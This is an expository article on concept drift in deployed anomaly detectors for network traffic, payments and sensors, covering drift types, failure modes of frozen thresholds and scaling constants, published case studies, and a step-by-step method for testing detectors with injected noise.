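# Concept drift in deployed anomaly detectors and the use of injected noise to simulate it

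## Basic terms of anomaly detection and concept drift

An anomaly detector is a model that scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Banks use such detectors on card payments, factories on machine sensors, and network operators on traffic. Developers fit a detector to data from one period and then run it on data from later periods, which may differ. Researchers call such a change in the data concept drift. It can cause a detector to raise alarms over harmless inputs or miss real anomalies. Because future data isn't available yet, testers often add random noise to existing data to simulate drift, then measure how many more errors the detector makes.

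### How a learned detector works

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality. If p⁺(x) is the probability density of normal inputs at x, the anomalies are the inputs for which p⁺(x) is at or below some small cutoff. Developers usually don't know p⁺, so they estimate it, directly or indirectly, from examples. Labelled anomalies help only a little, because they are rare and anomalies vary too much for a few examples to cover every kind. Developers therefore usually train on unlabelled data and assume that most of it is normal. A few unnoticed anomalies in that data distort the model somewhat, because it learns to treat similar inputs as normal.

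In a hypothetical example, a monitor on an office network records a few numbers, or features, for each device every minute: connections opened, bytes sent, and distinct addresses contacted. The developers train it on traffic from March, which they believe is almost entirely harmless, and switch it on in April. *Kitsune* (2018) describes a real system of this type. It consists of many autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress an input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic rebuilds normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the size of the error can serve as the anomaly score.

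Reconstruction error is one of several anomaly scores. An older method, which *ARES* (2022) lists among its predecessors, uses the distance from an input to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data. A density model gives a score such as −log p̂(x), where p̂ is the estimated density, so improbable inputs score high. For sequential data, a model can forecast the next readings and use the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome as the score, as in *Real-Time Proactive Anomaly Detection via Forward and Backward Forecast Modeling* (2026). All of these scores measure how unfamiliar an input is relative to the training data, not how harmful it is. A harmless backup job that is absent from the training data may score high, while an intruder who copies files slowly during office hours may score low.

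The threshold turns the score into a decision. In *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which deals with engine sensors, the threshold is μ + λσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reconstruction errors on the training set and λ is a multiplier such as 2.5. A larger λ gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training error, so 5% of the training inputs lie above it. On a network that produces 10,000 device-minutes a day, this would produce about 500 alarms a day even if nothing had changed and nobody had attacked.

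Both rules give a frozen threshold, which the developers set before deployment and do not adjust on the test data. Published evaluations often choose the threshold differently. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) uses the one with the best F1 score (a measure of accuracy defined below) on the validation or test set. An operator could not choose a threshold by its results on the test set, because the labels of future data are not available when the detector goes into service. This practice also conceals drift, because a threshold fitted to the test data compensates for part of the change.

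### Measures of performance

Each decision a detector makes has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an alarm on an anomaly, and a false positive (FP) is an alarm on a normal input. A false negative (FN) is an anomaly that raises no alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a normal input that raises no alarm. The common measures combine the counts of these outcomes.

| Measure | Definition | Depends on the chosen threshold? | Moves with the anomaly rate alone? |
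|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct | Yes | Yes |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalies that trigger an alarm | Yes | No |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal inputs that trigger an alarm | Yes | No |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | Yes | Yes |
| Area under the ROC curve | Area under recall plotted against false-alarm rate, over all thresholds | No | No |
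| Area under the precision-recall curve | Area under precision plotted against recall, over all thresholds | No | Yes |

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means it is perfect.

The last column of the table matters more than it may seem. Write π for the share of anomalies in the data, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

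precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose the network monitor has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Among 10,000 device-minutes with 100 attacks, it catches 80 attacks and raises 198 false alarms, which gives a precision of 29% and an F1 of 0.42. If 1,000 of the 10,000 device-minutes are attacks instead, the same monitor has a precision of 82% and an F1 of 0.81, although it is no better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary traffic.

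Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, showed that F1 can depend heavily on the evaluation protocol. They tested one type of model on a well-known network-intrusion dataset under several protocols. With an ordinary split of the data and a threshold from the training set, the average F1 was 0.102. It rose to 0.971 when they moved the anomalies left over from training into the test set, shrank the normal part of the test set and picked the best threshold on the test data. The area under the ROC curve stayed near 0.74 throughout. They therefore recommend the ROC area for comparing detectors, and their case for that use is strong.

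The area under the ROC curve is a weaker measure for a deployed detector. If drift adds the same amount to every score, the ranking of inputs and the ROC area stay the same, but many more normal inputs may score above a fixed threshold. Because an operator has to deal with the alarms at that threshold, an evaluation under drift also needs the false-alarm rate and recall there.

### What can change in the data

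Let X stand for an input and Y for its label, with Y = 1 for an anomaly and Y = 0 for a normal input. Concept drift is a difference in the joint distribution of the two between times t and u:

P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y).

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, equivalently define drift as a statistical dependence between the data and their time of arrival, so that a record carries some information about when it arrived. They also warn that some authors reserve "concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and call a change in P(X) "data drift". Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, use the term more broadly for any change in the joint distribution, and find this usage in a growing number of publications.

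The joint distribution factors into P(X) · P(Y|X), and either factor can change.

Input drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs. Many papers call it virtual drift, or covariate shift when P(Y|X) stays the same. On the office network, for example, video calls might grow from a rarity in March to a fifth of all traffic in June while remaining harmless. Lu and colleagues observe that drift in P(X) alone does not move the decision boundary. This is true of the ideal boundary between two labelled classes, but the boundary of a typical anomaly detector follows the density of its training inputs. The detector may therefore score video calls as anomalies simply because they were rare in the training data.

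Label-relation drift, commonly called real drift, is a change in P(Y|X), that is, in which inputs count as anomalous. Suppose the company bans a remote-access tool in May and some employees keep using it as before. Their traffic is the same as in March, when it was normal, but it is now a violation that the security team wants to catch.

The anomaly rate, P(Y), can change too. In an attack campaign, attacks might go from one device-minute in a thousand to one in fifty while still looking like earlier attacks. It is then convenient to factor the joint distribution as P(Y) · P(X|Y), because only P(Y) changes. A detector with a frozen threshold keeps its recall and false-alarm rate, but its precision rises. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given input is an attack, P(Y|X), also changes. For a traffic pattern ten times as common among attacks as among normal minutes, it rises from about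 1% before the campaign to about 17% during it.

As this example suggests, real events tend to fall into several categories at once. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, state that the categories are not mutually exclusive. Holiday shopping is one example. Large payments are typical in the holiday season but suspicious in an ordinary week, so the same anomaly score can indicate normal behaviour at one time and an anomaly at another, as *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) notes. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, class the change in customers' holiday spending as real drift and a change in fraudsters' tactics as virtual drift. The reverse could also be argued, since new spending habits change the inputs and new tactics can change which inputs are fraudulent.

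### How drift unfolds over time

A second classification is based on how the drift unfolds over time. Cerqueira and colleagues describe each drift by its start, its end and its width, which is the distance from start to end.

Abrupt drift has a width of zero. For example, the company replaces its firewall overnight, and the traffic follows a new distribution from the next morning. In gradual drift, two distributions coexist while the new one takes a growing share. If the company swaps old laptops for new ones over three months, the monitor receives traffic from both in any given week. In incremental drift, a single distribution passes through many intermediate states, with no clear line between old and new. Traffic per device might rise by one per cent a week, for example. Khan and Sadaoui mention that some researchers treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift.

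In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as when the accounts department closes its books every December. A detector trained only on data from March has had no examples of December activity to learn from, even if that activity has occurred in previous years.

### Drift without labels

Input drift and label-relation drift are easiest to distinguish when correct labels arrive soon after each decision, since an operator can then track the error rate directly. Most anomaly detectors do not get such prompt labels. Labels may arrive late or never, and an analyst who investigates only the alarms learns nothing about the anomalies the detector missed. The operator can therefore observe P(X) but not P(Y|X).

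*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) briefly describes the mathematical limit behind this difficulty. Any statistic that an operator computes without labels is a function of X. If P(X) stays the same, so does the distribution of that statistic, even if P(Y|X) changes. The anomaly score is one such statistic. If employees keep using the banned remote-access tool at the old rate, the network monitor therefore produces the same distribution of scores and the same expected number of alarms as before, although it now misses violations that did not exist in March.

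*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on fraud data. The experimenters kept the input distribution fixed and progressively changed fraud labels until the recorded fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%. Their label-free monitoring system detected nothing in any of five monitoring windows. By the argument above, such a system cannot detect a pure change in P(Y|X), so this result does not test the argument.

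A drift monitor is a procedure that tracks a deployed model's inputs, scores or errors for signs that the data have changed. Without labels, it can track only the inputs and scores. In practice, operators use a change in P(X) as a proxy, assuming, as Cerqueira and colleagues put it, that drift in the features or predictions indicates a possible loss of performance. The proxy can work when P(X) and P(Y|X) change together, so *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts this mixed drift as detectable. But the proxy can also cause false alarms. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025), a survey of learning on small connected devices, reports that methods which use only the data and ignore the model are over-sensitive and generate many false drift alarms. For example, many changes in office traffic do not affect whether the network monitor catches intruders.

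### Why testers simulate drift

A developer who wants to know in April how a network monitor will perform in December has no December data to test it on. A time-ordered test partly addresses this problem. The developer trains the monitor on earlier records and tests it on later ones, which shows the effect of changes that have already happened. The records must be labeled and cover a long enough period, and future changes may not resemble past ones.

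Archives also rarely record when real drifts occurred. Without these dates, a tester cannot attribute a rise in errors to a particular change or decide whether a drift monitor signalled on time. Research on drift detection has therefore relied on artificial drift, whose dates the experimenter sets. According to *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026), experiments in the field almost always use synthetic data streams for this reason, even though they may not represent real data reliably.

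A compromise is to add artificial drift to real data. *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams* (2020) uses five real datasets, including a collection of network intrusions from 1999. It shuffles the records to remove any unknown drift, then introduces sudden changes. Cerqueira and colleagues also shuffle their data. However, shuffling also destroys daily and seasonal patterns, which are a large part of normal traffic on an office network.

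A noise test is a much simpler way to simulate drift. The tester adds random noise to the test inputs of a trained detector and compares the detector's errors on the noisy and clean inputs. The noise level, ε, is the standard deviation of the noise as a fraction of each feature's standard deviation in the training data. If the number of connections per minute had a standard deviation of 40 in March, ε = 0.1 means noise with a standard deviation of 4 connections. The tester needs no later data or drift dates, so they can run the test on the day training ends.

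## How drift makes a deployed detector fail

Drift in normal behaviour mostly causes false alarms, while drift in the anomalies mostly makes the detector miss them. Other failures come from numbers that the developers stored with the model, such as scaling constants and the alarm threshold.

### When normal behaviour changes

Normal events vastly outnumber anomalies, so if even a small fraction of them stops resembling the training data, the detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

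Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, measured this effect at a large power-grid company in China. They collected logs from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks, starting in October 2021. For each device they trained DeepLog, a neural network that predicts the next log entry and raises an alarm when the actual entry is not among its top predictions. An analyst checked the alarms. The table shows how many false alarms the detectors raised without updates on three devices that the researchers chose as representative.

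| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18 | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No significant shift found |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | Number of users and use of file transfer |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | Order in which services ran, after a system update |

DeepLog learns sequences of events, so a new order was enough to cause thousands of false alarms on device C. The researchers had no record of the true anomalies in these logs, so they could not count how many DeepLog missed.

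On a labelled supercomputer log, a DeepLog model without updates had F1 scores of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.42 over three successive test periods. The decline came from false alarms rather than misses. False alarms rose from 2,404 in the first period to 6,585 in the third. The error counts imply that precision fell from about 60% to about 27%, while recall stayed above 95% throughout.

Such changes can also be routine. Some systems alternate between several normal patterns, and *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) reports that existing detectors often wrongly flag the transition itself as an anomaly.

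### When anomalies come to resemble normal behaviour

A detector trained only on normal data may still miss anomalies when abnormal behaviour drifts, because its recall depends on how far the anomalies lie from normal inputs. For example, an intruder who starts copying files more slowly may stop triggering alarms. Han and colleagues describe such detectors as immune to this drift because the detectors never learned what the old anomalies looked like. That is true of the training, but the researchers also concede that performance depends on the anomalies.

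*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint, shows that such a failure can occur with few false alarms. It concerns classifiers trained on labelled attacks, not anomaly detectors, and uses data from a test network on which different attacks ran on different days. With a random split of the records, three types of classifier had an F1 of about 0.8, averaged over fifteen classes of traffic. When the experimenters trained them on the first 60% of the data and tested them on the rest, the average fell to 0.02. The false-alarm rate of one of the classifiers, a random forest, was still only 0.11%, because almost all the errors were misses.

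The decline came from seven attack families that were missing from the training data, not from the passage of time. As a control, the experimenters trained on the earliest 60% of each class and tested on the latest 40%, and F1 stayed at about 0.8. A classifier cannot predict a class it has no label for, so its recall on the missing families had to be zero. An anomaly detector can flag a new kind of attack and misses it only if it looks ordinary enough, but that failure would be just as hard to notice.

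The type of detector matters as well as the type of drift. In *Behavioral instability in anomaly-based intrusion detection systems under concept drift*, Rasheed and Alobaedy (2026) compared detectors over time on three intrusion datasets. On a dataset of industrial device traffic, an autoencoder and a Gaussian mixture model (a density model made of several bell curves) caught almost all the attacks. An Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to inputs that take few splits to isolate, had recall close to zero on the same dataset. Rasheed and Alobaedy call this near-zero recall "total blindness", contrast it with "sensitivity inflation", and warn that summary measures such as F1 can hide both.

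### Stale constants and thresholds

Developers usually rescale each feature before the model receives it, so that features with large numbers don't dominate. A common formula is

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Suppose that devices on the office network opened an average of 200 connections a minute in March, with a standard deviation of 40. If the average rises to 260 by June, a typical minute has z = 1.5 instead of 0. A change in spread has a similar effect even if the average stays the same. If the counts follow a normal distribution and their standard deviation doubles to 80, the share of minutes more than three stored standard deviations from the mean rises from 0.27% to 13%.

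Another method maps the smallest training value to 0 and the largest to 1. *Adaptive Normalization in Streaming Data* (2019) gives the example of a feature whose range moves from 20–40 to 80–100. If the system still scales by the old minimum and maximum, the new values fall between 3 and 4, far outside the intended range. Some systems cap such values at 1, so every input then has the same value for this feature and the detector can no longer use it to distinguish normal inputs from anomalies.

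The frozen threshold becomes outdated in a similar way, because it gives the intended false-alarm rate only while the scores of normal inputs keep the same distribution. If the scores fall, the threshold becomes too high and the detector misses more anomalies.

A detector can also rank inputs very well but have a badly placed threshold. *RankShift* (2026) describes a detector for changes in categorical data. On the second half of a system log, the detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.983, but it caught only 21% of the anomalies at a threshold intended to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%. A ROC curve with 21% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate can have an area of at most 0.961. If both results come from the same test windows, the actual false-alarm rate was therefore about 2% or lower. A looser threshold would then have caught more anomalies within the 5% limit.

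### A worked example of a shift in scores

A simple model shows how much damage a moderate shift can do. Suppose the scores of normal events follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of anomalies follow N(4,1). The frozen threshold is 3.09, and the detector scores one million normal events and 100 anomalies each day.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a value drawn from N(0,1) is below z. The false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(3.09) = 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms a day. Recall is 1 − Φ(3.09 − 4) = Φ(0.91) = 82%. The detector therefore raises about 1,083 alarms a day, and 82 of them are correct, so its precision is 7.6%.

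The table includes cases in which all scores rise or fall by 1, for example because a stored scaling constant is out of date. It also includes two cases in which only one group of scores moves.

| Change in scores | False alarms a day | Recall | Precision | F1 | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 82% | 7.6% | 0.14 | 0.998 |
| All rise by 1 | 18,309 | 97% | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.998 |
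| All fall by 1 | 22 | 46% | 68% | 0.55 | 0.998 |
| Only normal scores rise by 1 | 18,309 | 82% | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.983 |
| Only anomalous scores fall by 1 | 1,001 | 46% | 4.4% | 0.08 | 0.983 |

The area under the ROC curve is the same in the first three rows because shifting every score by the same amount does not change their ranking. In all three, the difference between an anomalous score and a normal one has a Gaussian distribution with mean 4 and variance 2, so the area is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998.

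When all scores rise by 1, the failure is obvious because the analysts receive about 18,400 alarms a day instead of 1,083, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct. Recall improves to 97%, but this helps little if nobody has time to examine so many alarms.

When all scores fall by 1, the detector misses 54 anomalies a day instead of 18, yet it appears to have improved. Alarms drop from 1,083 to 68 a day, and about two thirds of those 68 are correct. Even F1, which takes misses into account, rises from 0.14 to 0.55. Some operators might accept 36 more misses a day in return for 979 fewer false alarms. They could have made that trade at the start by raising the threshold to 4.09, but drift causes the same change without their knowledge.

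The failure is even harder to notice when only the anomaly scores move. Recall again falls to 46%, but the total number of alarms drops only from 1,083 to 1,047. If events are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 33, so a drop of this size on one day could easily be chance. The area under the ROC curve falls to 0.983, the same value as when only the normal scores move. An operator can therefore see from the area that the detector has got worse, but not whether to expect more false alarms or more missed attacks.

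A change in a small part of normal behaviour can also cause many false alarms. If 1% of normal events take on a new pattern with scores distributed as N(3,1), those 10,000 events cause about 4,600 false alarms a day, more than four times as many as all normal events caused before the change. The area under the ROC curve falls only to 0.995.

Real scores seldom follow such neat distributions, and drift can also change their spread and shape.

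### Ten years of network traffic

For a long-term measurement, *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) used Kyoto-2006+, a dataset of network traffic recorded at Kyoto University between November 2006 and December 2015. Most of the traffic went to 348 honeypots, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so nearly all of this traffic counts as malicious, and anomalies make up 89.5% of the dataset.

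The researchers trained eleven detectors on normal traffic from 2006 to 2010. They tested the detectors on other records from those years, on records from 2011 to 2013, and on records from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for five of them.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor (compares the density around an input with that around its neighbours) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
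| Isolation Forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BERT (a language model that predicts hidden features from the others) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| SO-GAAL (a generative adversarial network) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The results for 2014 and 2015 are worse than chance for most detectors. At an area of 0.20, a normal record usually scores higher than an anomaly. Moving the threshold cannot fix this reversed ranking, unlike the uniform shift in the worked example. Labelled anomalies would not have prevented it either. XGBoost, a classifier trained on both normal and malicious records, fell from an area of 0.998 in the first period to 0.986 in the second and 0.387 in the third.

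Dragoi and colleagues found that normal traffic in 2014 and 2015 was very different from the normal traffic in the training data, while anomalies had become similar to it, so both kinds of drift happened at once. One likely cause they mention is that the share of DNS traffic, the lookups that translate names into network addresses, rose from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. Han and colleagues analysed the same dataset and found that fewer than 0.2% of flows used UDP, a basic transport protocol, from 2011 to 2013, but more than 85% did afterwards.

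In the yearly results in the appendix to *AnoShift*, BERT's area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.91 in every year from 2006 to 2013, then fell to 0.24 in 2014 and recovered slightly to 0.39 in 2015. *AnoShift* concludes that performance degrades consistently as the test data move further from the training period, but these results are better evidence of one large break than of gradual decline.

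The break may also be larger than most networks would experience. All the normal traffic came from a single machine that ran a mail server and a DNS service for one domain. A change in what that machine did could alter almost all the normal data at once, whereas an office network with hundreds of devices would probably change more slowly. The researchers also chose this dataset partly because it showed a clear natural shift, which they had not found in several collections of system logs. On one 244-day log, a detector scored 72% in the earliest period and about 76% in the latest.

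Preprocessing accounts for part of the decline before 2014. The researchers had sorted connection duration and the bytes sent in each direction into fixed bins. Without the bins, the autoencoder's area fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 between the first two periods, instead of from 0.81 to 0.44, and the Isolation Forest's area did not fall until 2014. Even without the bins, both areas then fell sharply, to 0.31 and 0.33. The researchers suggest that binning may make more of the values in the latest data rare.

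The anomaly rate also changed over the years, which affects the areas under the precision-recall curve that the researchers report alongside the ROC results. The effect is clearest for SO-GAAL, whose ranking was close to chance in all three periods. Between the first period and the last, its precision-recall area still rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for anomalies and fell from 0.59 to 0.11 for normal records. When a detector ranks at random, these areas follow each class's share of the data. Dragoi and colleagues take the falling area for normal records as a sign that normal traffic was changing, but a growing share of anomalies would lower it too. The ROC results are safer evidence, although they don't show how many false alarms a frozen threshold would have produced.

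### Payment fraud over four periods

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) found a much smaller decline for a fraud detector. Ozechi trained an Isolation Forest on the earliest 60% of a public dataset of about 590,000 transactions, then applied it unchanged to the remaining 40%, split into four equal consecutive windows. Between the first and last windows, F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 46%.

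Both measures depend on the fraud rate, which was 4.32%, 3.49%, 3.13% and 3.75% in the four windows. If the detector had kept its recall and false-alarm rate from the first window, its F1 at the last window's fraud rate would have been between 0.24 and 0.27, depending on its recall. The lower fraud rate therefore explains at most about 0.03 of the 0.07 decline in F1. Performance also continued to fall from the third window to the fourth, although the fraud rate rose. Ozechi notes that the steepest decline in performance, between the second and third windows, coincided with what he calls the largest fall in the fraud rate, but his own figures show that the largest fall was between the first and second windows.

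Ozechi attributes the decline to input drift. Depending on the window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution from the training period, and two tests found no label-relation drift. One test trained a classifier to tell old transactions from new ones and checked whether the fraud labels improved its accuracy. The labels did not, but this is weak evidence. Fewer than 5% of the transactions were fraudulent, so even a considerable change in which transactions were fraudulent might hardly affect overall accuracy. The other test found no significant drop in the performance of a classifier trained on the old fraud labels, which supports his conclusion more strongly.

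Retraining recovered only a small part of the loss. Ozechi trained a new Isolation Forest on each of the four windows and tested each model on every window. The model trained on the third window had the best F1 in the last window, 0.22 compared with 0.20 for the original model, and an operator could have achieved this in practice. The same model also had the best F1 in the first window, 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the original, but an operator could not have used it then because it was trained on later data.

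### Traffic from connected devices

*Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda, 2025) compared a frozen model with models that learn continuously, using traffic from connected devices such as sensors and cameras. Each test stream had four phases, and each phase mixed harmless traffic with one type of attack. The frozen model was a random forest trained on labelled traffic from the first phase. The main alternative, an adaptive random forest, learned from each record's correct label immediately after classifying it, and replaced decision trees whose performance had declined.

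Over 30 runs, the frozen model, which was never updated, had an average F1 of 0.638, and the adaptive model averaged 0.988. The frozen model's F1 ranged from 0.380 to 0.859. Its precision and recall both averaged about 65%, so it raised false alarms and missed anomalies. The researchers acknowledge that operators cannot label traffic as quickly as the adaptive model requires. They therefore regard the adaptive model's result as an upper bound and the frozen model's result as a lower bound.

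The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers built the streams. In preliminary tests on a single dataset, the frozen model still performed well when new types of attack appeared. Carnier and colleagues attributed this to the uniformity of the data, since test networks tend to have few devices and repetitive traffic. To make the drift as strong as possible, they combined three public datasets in pairs and switched from one dataset to the other at each new phase.

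Each switch changed the devices, network addresses and packet sizes as well as the attack. It also changed the anomaly rate, which ranged from 25% to 56% across the phases and directly affects F1. The frozen model's low score may therefore reflect a move between test networks more than any change a single network would undergo over time.

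## How to run a noise test

In a noise test, only the noise differs between the clean run and the noisy run, so it must be responsible for any change in the detector's errors. The steps are:

1. Train the detector on clean data, then freeze the model, the preprocessing and the alarm threshold.
2. Take a labelled test set that played no part in training or in setting the threshold.
3. Measure each feature's standard deviation, σ_j, in the training data.
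4. Add noise to the test inputs at several noise levels ε, including ε = 0.
5. Repeat each level with several random seeds.
6. Plot the false-alarm rate, recall and any other measures against ε, with intervals.

For record i and feature j, the noisy value is

x'_ij = x_ij + η_ij, with η_ij drawn independently from N(0, ε²σ_j²).

*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to classifiers of network attacks, with ε at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. Scaling by σ_j makes the noise added to each feature proportional to that feature's usual variation, whatever its unit.

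### Freezing the detector and choosing the test set

Preprocessing often includes more than scaling. Ozechi, for example, derived rules for selecting features and filling in missing values from the first period only, then applied them unchanged to later data. A noise test also needs fixed preprocessing, because refitting on noisy inputs undoes part of the disturbance. At ε = 1, noise raises a feature's standard deviation by 41%, so rescaling by the new standard deviation shrinks every deviation from the mean by 29%.

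Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on 20,000 harmless validation flows (a flow is a summary record of one network connection), aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 20,000 flows, sampling error typically moves the actual rate by about 0.07 percentage points, compared with about 0.44 points for 500 flows.

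Some systems draw a new validation sample on every run. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes two such systems and warns that the threshold changes with the random seed even if the detector and dataset stay the same. It recommends choosing the validation data once and publishing that data, the threshold rule and the final threshold.

The test set should come from the same period as the training data, because with a later one, the result at ε = 0 would already include real drift. Duplicates also make the clean result too good and the decline too steep. If a detector scores an input by its distance to the nearest training record, a test record with an exact copy in the training data scores zero, and any noise raises that score. Before splitting the data, Zaro removed about 385,000 of 2.1 million flows, almost all of them exact copies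 of others.

### Where to add the noise

If the preprocessing only subtracts the training mean and divides by σ_j, the noise can be added before or after it. Adding noise from N(0, ε²σ_j²) to the raw feature has the same effect as adding noise from N(0, ε²) to the standardised one.

With other preprocessing, it matters whether the tester adds noise before or after it. Suppose a system rescales byte counts so that the training values run from 0 to 1, and a few huge transfers leave the standard deviation at only 0.02. If the tester adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the rescaled values, the noise is five times the feature's own standard deviation, so ε is 5, not 0.1. Adding noise to the raw values is the better default, because the noise then passes through the same steps as a real change in the data.

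The main reason to depart from this default is skewed data. Zaro applied his disturbances after taking logarithms and standardising, so a fixed step multiplied one plus the feature's size instead of adding to it. For the typical feature, a step of 0.05 multiplied this quantity by about 1.18, a step of 0.2 by 1.9, and a step of 0.5 by 5.0. Reporting these factors is good practice, since few readers would guess that half a standard deviation means a fivefold change.

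### Which features and records to disturb

Adding noise to all features is the simplest choice, but the total size of the noise grows with the number of features. In standardised units, noise moves a record by about ε√d, where d is the number of features. At ε = 0.1, that is about 0.3 for 10 features and 0.9 for 82. At the same ε, a detector with more features is therefore tested with a larger disturbance.

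Adding noise to a few features can show which of them the detector depends on. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) scrambled either the top or the bottom quarter of features, and accuracy fell significantly only when the top quarter was scrambled. *Task-Sensitive Concept Drift Detector with Constraint Embedding* (2021) similarly selects features by how informative they are about the label, then adds noise to them to simulate gradual drift. The choice of features can decide the result. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a classifier scored 100% on one dataset with noise on selected flow features, but 33% with strong noise on all of them.

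The physical system sometimes determines which features should receive noise. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested safety monitors for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and injects insulin. They added random noise to the sensor readings but not to the controller's commands. A reasonable plan is to add noise to all the features that could plausibly vary in this way, then repeat the test with one group of features at a time.

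Testers also have to decide whether to disturb normal inputs, anomalies or both. If they disturb both, they can still measure the effect on normal inputs by the false-alarm rate and the effect on anomalies by recall. Disturbing only one class distorts any measure that compares the two. For instance, if only the anomalies are noisy, the detector may score them higher because of the noise, which raises the area under the ROC curve for a reason unrelated to attacks. Zaro disturbed only attack flows, but he was simulating attackers who alter their own traffic.

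Not every record needs noise. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) disturbed 10%, 50% or 100% of the samples in two image datasets to see how soon statistical tests noticed. A test on each dimension separately needed 50 samples when all were noisy, 200 when half were, and 10,000 when a tenth were. For a detector that judges each record on its own, one fully noisy run is enough. If a share q of normal inputs is noisy, the expected false-alarm rate is

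f = (1 − q)f₀ + q f_ε,

where f₀ and f_ε are the rates on clean and fully noisy inputs. The formula fails for detectors that read sequences, because one noisy record can affect the scores of its neighbours.

### Types of noise

Zhou and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because its variance is easy to measure and because the central limit theorem makes it a reasonable model for errors that are the sum of many small independent ones. Neither reason justifies using it to model a stuck sensor or a corrupted record. Large errors matter especially to an anomaly detector, because its threshold lies in the tail of the scores. *BERTector* (2025) therefore tests Poisson, uniform and Laplace noise as well as Gaussian. For a fair comparison, every type needs the same standard deviation, as in this table.

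| Type of noise | How to draw it | Draws beyond three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Normal distribution with standard deviation εσ_j | 0.27% |
| Laplace | Laplace distribution with scale εσ_j/√2 | 1.4% |
| Uniform | Any value between −√3εσ_j and +√3εσ_j, equally likely | None |
| Random sign | Either −εσ_j or +εσ_j, equally likely | None |

If a detector's false-alarm rate is much higher under Laplace noise than under Gaussian noise, rare large errors are probably causing the alarms.

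Noise can also have a pattern in time. Independent errors tend to cancel when a detector averages many readings, and averaging 30 cuts their standard deviation by a factor of 5.5. A miscalibrated sensor makes the same error in every reading, so averaging does not help. To imitate it, a tester can draw one error per feature and apply it to a whole block of records. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds fresh Gaussian noise only within a chosen interval, which imitates a temporary disturbance. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026) raises the noise's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through a series and leaves the mean unchanged.

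Other tests increase the noise window by window, as the fraud experiment in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* did. This is useful for testing a drift monitor or a detector that keeps learning. It adds little for a frozen detector that scores each record separately, because each window only gives one point on the curve of errors against ε, measured from fewer records.

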